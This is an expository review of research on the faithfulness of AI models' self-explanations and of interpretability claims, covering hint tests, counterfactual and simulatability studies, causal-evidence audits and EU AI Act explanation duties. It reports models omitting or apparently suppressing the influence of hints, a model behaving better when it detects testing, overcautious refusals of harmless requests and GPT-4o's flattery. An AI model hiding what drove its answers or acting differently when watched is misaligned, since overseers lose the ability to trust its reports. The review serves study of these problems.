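| The change moved the answer | Correct mention | Missing cause |
| The change made no difference | False cause | Correct omission |

The hint test covers only the first row. A model that repeated every detail of its prompt would get a perfect score on that row, so some researchers count all four cases.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used hints to show that reasoning text can be systematically misleading. They either arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the answers followed a pattern or suggested an answer outright. These hints swayed the models, but the reasoning texts did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39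 percent. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a text is complete.

Later results vary much more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The share of texts that mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. The results also depend on how the texts are classified, as three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

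A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer learns much less about what influenced it.

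These rates determine how much a reader can conclude from silence. Suppose a user lets slip her own opinion, and the reply agrees with her without mentioning it. Let s be the chance that such an opinion sways the model, and m the chance that the explanation mentions it when it does. If explanations never mention an opinion that made no difference, then

P(swayed | not mentioned) = s(1 − m) / (1 − sm).

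In Young's experiment, hints changed the answer a little under 30 percent of the time. If s is 0.3 and m is 0.25, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, silence lowers the chance that the opinion was responsible only from 30 to 24 percent. If m is 0.9, silence lowers it to 4 percent, so silence is much stronger evidence when it comes from a model with a high m.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test because an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. A network's computation is spread over a great many parts, so any account of it in sentences has to omit a lot. People also leave most causes out of their explanations, and nobody calls them unfaithful for it.

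They ran the test on three small models and found that at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts failed it. They then gave the failed texts two other tests. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. Many of these texts passed, including more than half for some models.

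The two tests can disagree because they measure different things. The three-dots test measures whether the text helped to produce the answer, while the hint test measures whether the source of the answer is mentioned in the text. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for A, and the argument then leads it to choose A. The text helped to produce the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava found such texts can, but a reader would still think that the argument alone had determined it.

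They also had the models answer each question many times, and measured the chance that at least one of k texts mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90 percent with 16 texts. They take the rise as a sign that the texts are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13 percent of the time would reach 89 percent in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally reads only one text. For hints hidden in formatting or in the prompt's metadata, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

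An omission can mislead, depending on what the reader infers from it. Listeners usually assume that a speaker will mention anything important. A reader who assumes the same of a model's explanation will conclude that the professor's opinion didn't matter, so an incomplete explanation can mislead her as much as a false one.

The hint test has a different weakness, which is that planted hints change newer models' answers less often. If a hint doesn't change the answer, there is no influence for the explanation to mention. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness.

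### Comparing what matters with what gets mentioned

Researchers can test an explanation without planting a hint by changing a detail already in the question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man (A) or a 26-year-old woman (B). It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose A, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

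Their method extends this to every concept in a question. A second language model lists the concepts, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. For each concept C, the researchers calculate two numbers:

- **Effect:** the average of D[p(answer | C changed) ‖ p(answer | original)], where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that Bogdan and colleagues used for sentences.
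- **Mention rate:** the share of explanations that imply C influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between how much a concept affects the model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention it. It is 1 if mention rates rise exactly in line with effects, and negative if explanations tend to mention less influential concepts more often.

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical questions |
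|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from 30 questions with 50 answers per question, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the models means little. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, which made the question no less ambiguous, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help.

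Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations hid the influence of safety measures, meaning training to avoid potentially harmful answers. The experiment shows only that mentioning wealth made the models hold back, but safety training is a likely reason, as it is for the balloon refusal.

A model can get a good overall score despite an omission like this. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. The men's wealth had three-quarters as much effect, but the explanations mentioned it only 2 percent of the time. A reader who knows only the score can't tell which cause is missing from an explanation. A list of the concepts that the model usually leaves out would be more useful, because she could check for those.

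### Can a reader predict the next answer?

An explanation scores well on simulatability if it helps the reader predict what the model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement is accurate, anyone can use it to work out when the model will refuse too much or too little.

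The result depends on which new questions the researchers choose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) changed yes-or-no questions in four ways based on Grice's maxims. They also had three language models write follow-up questions freely. They applied the maxims to the questions, so the study doesn't test whether a model's explanations follow them.

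In the human part of the study, 28 student volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the new one, first without its explanation and then with it.

| How the new question differs | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses an assumption (quality, relation) | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
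| Swaps a key word (relation, quantity) | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthens or weakens a claim (quantity) | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds context (relation, manner) | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from making a second attempt, but the explanations evidently made people much more confident in their predictions with hardly any gain in accuracy. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous,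 and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 31 percentage points and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15. They reason that the stronger judge gained less because it could already predict many answers.

Much of the judges' gain comes from how their answers were scored. Judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to guess. On questions that strengthened or weakened a claim, with GPT-4's reasoning text as the explanation, the weaker judge guessed 54 percent of the time without the explanation and 88 percent with it. Its guesses were right about equally often (87 and 86 percent), but its official accuracy rose from 46 to 77 percent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would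 have risen from 69 to 83 percent, a gain less than half as large.

Model judges were poor substitutes for people in this study. A judge's prediction matched the human one about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A gain for a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a person would gain anything.

Judges can also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the judges scored above 70 percent when they saw only the task and the names of the categories. They apparently solved the task themselves and assumed the classifier would agree. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the judges averaged 71.2 percent whether the explanation linked "dentist"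 to teeth and dentistry or to professors and scholarship.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns its judge not to assume that the model will answer correctly. Such instructions may not be enough. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told their judges to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell. Their judges were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

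### The case for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In a typical pair, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer, then assesses another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. Predictors try to guess the second answer. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

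(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that explanations deliver. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means explanations made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a gain of about 0.35. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

All five predictors were language models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The two most accurate predictors improved by about five percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12, so a well-informed reader might gain less than the average suggests.

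Predictors might also benefit from any sensible discussion of the case, whichever model wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. At least 88 percent of the gain remained. For example, it fell from 0.359 to 0.317 for the GPT-5 models and from 0.350 to 0.332 for Gemma 3. Predictors apparently learned mostly how language models in general decide such cases.

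The small remainder still matters because it appeared in all five model families. It counts against Sarkar's view that a self-explanation has no special connection to the process behind the answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, while Claude's listed pay, position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and a longer stay at the company, all five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given GPT-5.2's explanation and wrongly when given Claude's.

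*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same mixture. A judge model predicted models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3's reasoning text improved predictions of its own answers by 24 percentage points, and of two other models' answers by 18. Neither reasoning text nor explanations written after the answer are better in general. Reasoning text helped far more in Hong and Roth's study, where the later explanations added only three to four points, but Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations beat their much longer reasoning texts.

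### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest models and about 7 percent for the frontier models of the time. The label is somewhat too strong, because they did not check whether the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation. The percentages also leave out cases where an explanation misled only some of the predictors.

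In one of these cases, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The dataset of moral dilemmas like this had the lowest average gain of the seven, at 0.06, compared with 0.43 for diabetes. For one Gemma model the gain was −0.30, meaning that predictors did better on these questions without its explanations.

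An explanation can also predict behaviour well and still be false. Suppose the balloon model says it declines requests that could cause harm, when it is actually reacting to alarming words. Its explanation will correctly predict most of its behaviour, because dangerous requests tend to contain alarming words and harmless ones usually don't. The explanation fails only when a harmless request contains alarming words, as the one about balloons does, or a dangerous request lacks them. A user is most likely to ask for an explanation when the model refuses a harmless request, because the refusal surprises her.

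Whether a test detects this depends on which new questions it uses. Mayne and colleagues used real records, arguing that artificial edits often produce cases that make no medical sense. Their results describe the cases a user will ordinarily see, but factors that usually occur together in real records are hard to tell apart. Matton and colleagues changed one concept at a time, which separates the factors better but produces some unnatural questions. The results from real records are useful to a reader who wants to anticipate GPT-5.2's next diagnosis. After reading an explanation, a predictor should expect to be right about 82 times in 100 instead of 73, though this doesn't mean the explanation is 82 percent likely to be true. To find out what caused one particular answer, the reader needs a test that changes one concept at a time in that question.

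She can often run it herself, by changing the factor she suspects and asking again in a new conversation. But one attempt with each version isn't enough if the model's answers vary. Given the percentages in the nurse example, someone who asked once before swapping the genders and once after would see the model choose the same candidate both times in 40 percent of cases, and might conclude that gender was irrelevant. With 25 attempts at each version, she could expect candidate B's share to fall from about 74 to 30 percent, a drop that would be hard to attribute to chance.

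## What evidence supports a claim about a model's internal workings?

Researchers with access to a model's numerical settings can reach the activity inside the network, which a user can't do by swapping the genders in a prompt. They publish claims about the directions, features and circuits behind the model's behaviour. How credible these claims are depends on what the researchers did to the model. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

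### The ladder, applied to refusal

A network processes text in a series of stages called layers. Let h be the activity at one layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it answers.

**Association** means that the activity and the behaviour go together:

p(y = 1 | h) ≠ p(y = 1).

Someone who knows the model's internal activity can predict refusals better than someone who doesn't. Researchers usually show this by recording the activity for many prompts and training a probe to predict refusals from it.

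**Intervention** means that changing the activity changes the behaviour:

p(y = 1 | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(y = 1).

The "do" means that a researcher set the activity to h′ instead of waiting for it to occur. She might remove part of the activity (ablation), add a direction to it (steering), or copy in activity from a run on a different prompt (activation patching).

A **counterfactual** concerns one case that has already happened. If the model refused the request x₀, the claim is that it would have answered x₀ had the activity been h′:

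y(x₀) = 1, but y(x₀, h ← h′) = 0.

| Level | Finding | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from one layer | Refusal can be read from that layer | The layer produces refusals |
| Intervention | Changing the layer changes how often the model refuses | The layer affects refusal under the conditions tested | The layer is the only mechanism, or works the same way on new kinds of prompt |
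| Counterfactual | With a given change to the layer, the model would have answered the balloon request | That change would have altered this output | The same change would alter other outputs |

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Suppose an early layer detects alarming words. This leaves a trace in a later layer but causes the refusal by another route. A probe on the later layer will predict refusals well, even though changing the trace there wouldn't affect them. Similarly, an intervention might cut refusals from 60 to 40 percent on a set of prompts but make no difference to the prompt about balloons.

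Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That is true of people, who can't live through the same moment twice, but a network can process the same request again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point. A researcher could therefore rerun the balloon request without the refusal direction and see whether the model answers. Finding out whether the model would have answered if it hadn't judged the request dangerous is much harder, because she would have to know which change removes that judgement and leaves everything else alone.

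### Verbs that promise too much

Researchers often describe their results with verbs that imply stronger evidence than their experiments provide. For example, "The model represents danger in this layer" suggests that the model uses the information there. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available, and many probes that read different directions may do equally well.

The claim "This direction controls refusal" similarly goes beyond what a steering experiment shows. The experiment shows that adding the direction can change how often the model refuses. The direction may also change the model's politeness, or it may work by pushing the network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. Researchers would need further evidence, such as the same effect on quite different prompts, to show that it is the variable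 the model itself uses.

Saying that a component computes something is a stronger claim than saying that a task depends on it. If a model gets worse at a task when researchers remove a component, the component matters to the task, but the experiment doesn't show what the component does. Similarly, cutting a car's fuel line stops the car, but the fuel line doesn't compute the car's speed.

Even the word "the" can overstate a result, because "the circuit" implies that there are no others. Patching may show that one circuit is sufficient to change a behaviour, but networks often have backup routes that take over when researchers disable a circuit. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues, reports the result of an intervention, so "mediated" is a fair word by Joshi and colleagues' standards. Joad and colleagues later undermined the word "single"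 by finding several refusal directions.

### An audit of 186 claims

To measure how often wording outruns evidence, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about models' internal workings. Each claim received one score for its method and another for its wording, from 1 for association to 3 for counterfactual. The gap between claim and evidence is

gap = max(0, wording score − method score).

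Probing supports a claim at level 1, so using the verb "encodes" (level 3) for a probing result leaves a gap of 2. Patching supports a claim at level 2, so calling a patching result "the circuit" (level 3) leaves a gap of 1. A claim that is more cautious than its method allows has no gap.

Of the 185 claims that could receive both scores, 53.5 percent had a gap between the two (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 63). The gap was one level in 76 claims and two levels in 23. Gaps were just as common elsewhere in the papers as in the abstracts, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the result.

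| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of a paper's claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 0.64 |
| Locating stored knowledge | 3 | 0.50 |
| Other | 19 | 0.47 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 0.45 |
| Applied work | 7 | 0.35 |

Some of these groups are very small, but it makes sense that circuit papers have the highest rate and applied papers the lowest. Circuit researchers tend to write that a component "performs" or "moves" something, while engineers who report whether a monitoring tool worked need such verbs less often.

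The primary annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. People defined the levels and reviewed the reasoning for five example papers. Joshi and colleagues then had seven models, including Opus 4.5, score all the claims again from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 percent across the models. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42 percent, almost 12 points lower than in its first, interactive round. Agreement between the models on the wording scores was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the researchers' target of 0.6.

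The overall rate also depends on the scoring rules. A cautious "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper said elsewhere that other circuits might exist. When Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 gaps that rested only on conventional phrases like these, the rate fell to 47 percent.

The audit paper is also inconsistent about "encodes". Its rules classify the word as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for researchers at the end gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. A researcher who followed the checklist when reporting a probe would get the largest possible gap between claim and evidence in the audit.

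Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They think it shows that the field hasn't agreed on words that match its evidence. One of their example papers describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, and several groups have independently replicated its findings. Specialists may know that a colleague who writes "encodes" means only that a probe worked, but a journalist or regulator who reads the abstract probably doesn't, and will believe something that nobody tested.

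### Assumptions that papers leave out

A claim with a suitable verb can still depend on assumptions its readers never see. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching:

- The chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour.
- The patch doesn't activate a route that is normally dormant.
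- The measurement captures the behaviour of interest.

A study of refusal can mislead if it measures refusal too narrowly. For example, if a researcher counts a reply as a refusal only when it opens with "I'm sorry", a model that drops the apology but still withholds the answer will seem to have stopped refusing.

Lin and Liu describe a case where an intervention gave a misleading result. Makelov and colleagues patched what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. They then got the same change by patching a direction at right angles to the first. The first result alone would have seemed to confirm that the feature's direction caused the change.

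In economics, someone who claims that a job-training scheme raised wages has to say why the people who joined are comparable with those who didn't. Readers can then dispute that assumption. Lin and Liu want researchers who study neural networks to list their assumptions too, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Of ten papers examined on circuits, internal features, probes and related methods, none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. None ran a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, and three partly checked how sensitive their results were. Five papers used a good score, such as one for how well a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, in place of an argument that the circuit caused the behaviour. Three more did this in part. The other two kept the score and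 the argument separate, and both were studies of how such methods fail.

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. Requiring a separate section is also a strict test, since a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but the coders had seen only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't contain such a section, so this result adds almost nothing. Disclosure still matters whatever the counts, because readers can't assess an assumption they don't know about.

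### Readable labels for random networks

Labels for a model's internal features look like strong evidence because anyone can read them. A feature in this sense is a direction in the network's activity, not a part of its input. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a long list of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

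Here x is the activity at one point in a text, the d's are the directions, and the z's are their strengths. "Sparse" means nearly all the z's are zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to one concept.

Features can number in the tens of thousands, too many for people to label, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label, such as "expressions of kindness". To score the label, researchers check whether a language model can use it to pick out other text that activates the feature. A good score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output.

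Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good interpretability scores require a trained model. They took language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion numerical settings and replaced the settings with random numbers, producing networks that had learned nothing. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised networks, and labelled a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder.

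In many cases, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The scores were closest in the larger models, while in small models the labels for the trained networks scored clearly higher. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared. Labels then scored close to chance.

A random network still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so its activity preserves some of the structure of the text. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active on a particular word, such as "blow". A label naming that word will be accurate, even though the network can't write a sentence or refuse a request.

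Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained models and random networks that the label scores had missed, and they don't conclude that labelled features in trained models are meaningless. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in random networks still responded to only one word or a few. A label such as "requests that sound dangerous but are harmless" would therefore be harder to dismiss than one naming a single word, but researchers would still need an intervention to show that the feature affects refusals.

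Interventions don't necessarily show whether the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied trained language models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, each direction had to stay fairly close to its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for its labels, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It also did as well on an editing test (0.73 against 0.72). In this test, researchers use the features to make a model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

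This result is less damaging than the word "random" suggests, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6.

Their experiment with artificial data is a more direct test, because they knew which features the data contained. They generated it from 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. An autoencoder can therefore describe a network's activity fairly well with the wrong list of features.

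*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely repeat their analysis on a randomised copy of the network. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain responses. They had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to come out positive by chance. The 2025 paper gives a similar example, in which a probe on a randomised language model could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

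A probe for refusal might well succeed on a randomised network too, because dangerous requests contain distinctive words. If it did, its success on the trained network would be weak evidence about what that network had learned. Comparing the two networks can expose a false finding, but it can't show which of two explanations is correct if both fit the trained network and fail on the randomised one.

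### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, the rule "refuse any request containing 'blow up'" might predict a model's behaviour perfectly. But if the model first classifies the request as dangerous and then refuses, the rule is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it leaves out the classification step.

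In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the same two researchers set out what an explanation of a network's mechanism must do to count as valid:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network, not the product around it or the way the product selects words from the network's output.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to behaviour.
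- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

The refusal direction is a real pattern in the network, and claims about it are easy to test, but it is only one step in how the model refuses a request. A full explanation would also describe how the words of the request produce the direction and how the direction leads to an apology.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list about a dozen virtues from the philosophy of science for choosing between valid explanations. The list includes accuracy, consistency, unification (explaining several things together) and appeal to general laws. They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

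Fruitfulness is success on observations that nobody had when they made the explanation. If E is the explanation, then

accuracy = P(old observations | E) and fruitfulness = P(new observations | E).

An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit awkward results. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi express it as a score:

log P(old observations | E) − k(E),

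where k(E) measures how complicated the explanation is. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. An edit that improves the fit has to improve it by enough to pay for the added complexity. The formula captures only part of the idea, because it uses only old observations. A theory could have the best score today and still be easy to patch when a contrary result arrives tomorrow.

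One explanation of the balloon refusal, that the model reacts to real danger, is easy to vary because any harmless request the model declines can be attributed to overcaution. The other, that training tied an apology to certain words, is easier to refute because it predicts which harmless requests each version of the model that Kim and Kim retrained should decline more often. That prediction held clearly for "shoot" but less well for "kill" and "money", so this explanation is incomplete too.

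Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the virtues to assess methods. Circuit explanations do well on causal detail and falsifiability but badly on unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Explanations based on sparse autoencoders are easier to vary, because researchers can add features to the list without clear justification.

A compact proof uses an explanation of a model's workings to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the model. Running the model on every possible input would give its exact accuracy but take a very long time. If an explanation correctly says which parts of the computation matter, a program can use it to skip work and still prove a minimum accuracy. A better explanation gives a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed minimum, or both. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

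Some people doubt that simplicity is a sign of truth in a system as complicated as an AI model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what a terabyte-sized model contains, including the unusual cases where risks often arise. This is a strong objection to any short account of a whole model, but a weaker one to an account of a single behaviour, which can be short if it specifies where it stops applying.

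### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers judge work on models' internals mainly by its practical use. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes giving up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are problems that researchers can test on today's models and whose solutions should help make future models safe.

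*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a research team's experience with sparse autoencoders as one reason it changed its approach. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely improving how accurately a short list of active features could rebuild a model's activity, but it was unclear afterwards what the improved scores meant. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The paper still describes the method as useful for discovery.

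*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes its main example of success from Anthropic. In the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The review says the study didn't fully explain the mechanism but was enough to change the model's behaviour in a way that matters for safety.

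Successes of this kind were hard to find a few months earlier. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field but concedes that he had no safety success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used its internal activity to find the cause or fix it. AI Frontiers judges the record more harshly and argues for moving resources to methods that steer broad patterns of activity without first tracing circuits.

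Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the practical test as one kind of fruitfulness. Joshi and colleagues object to making it the only test. Success on a proxy task gives confidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. The disappointing classifiers support both sides. The practical test exposed a weakness that the usual scores did not show, but only because the researchers tried unfamiliar data.

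The Anthropic example also depends on a causal claim. Subtracting the direction could have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it could have disrupted the model and caused some of the bad behaviour. The 8 percent figure measures the model's hidden tendencies only if the first explanation is right. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help to distinguish the two explanations, because if general disruption caused the rise in bad behaviour, these subtractions should produce a similar rise.

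Whether an explanation is correct matters less when people can directly check the result they want. Suppose a developer removes a refusal direction and finds that her model now explains how to blow up a balloon but still declines to help with bombs. She can use the change for requests like those she tested without knowing whether the direction represented a judgement of danger or an instruction to decline. To tell customers that the change will work on requests she hasn't tried, she needs to know more about why it worked.

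## Would two analysts give a regulator the same explanation?

Companies will also have to explain some of their AI systems to regulators. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess credit, choose between job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must write technical documentation. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. The provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise for. It must also assess what technical measures will help organisations that use the system interpret its outputs.

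Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by these systems a right to an explanation. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of an AI credit score, she can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person thinks have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU law provides it. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

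In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the EU's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The documentation duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation did not change the date for Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That right probably has little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Act will also exempt systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

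In most cases the law doesn't require a second analyst. Of the uses listed alongside credit scoring, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need an outside body to examine their documentation before sale. That body may run its own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. Providers of the other systems check their own documentation, although authorities that enforce anti-discrimination law can ask to see it later.

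### Thousands of ways to find a circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two analysts would reach the same explanation of a system if both explained it by finding a circuit. Neither Annex IV nor Article 86 mentions circuits, and a provider could describe a system's general logic from its design and training alone. Mahale calls research on models' internals the obvious source of evidence for such explanations. That is debatable, but a provider who relies on a circuit needs to know whether someone else would have found a different one.

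The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a single task. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Software for finding circuits scores the network's 32,491 internal connections by how much they matter to the task and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. The analyst has to decide how to disable a connection, which altered sentences to compare against, how to measure the effect and what score a connection needs to be included.

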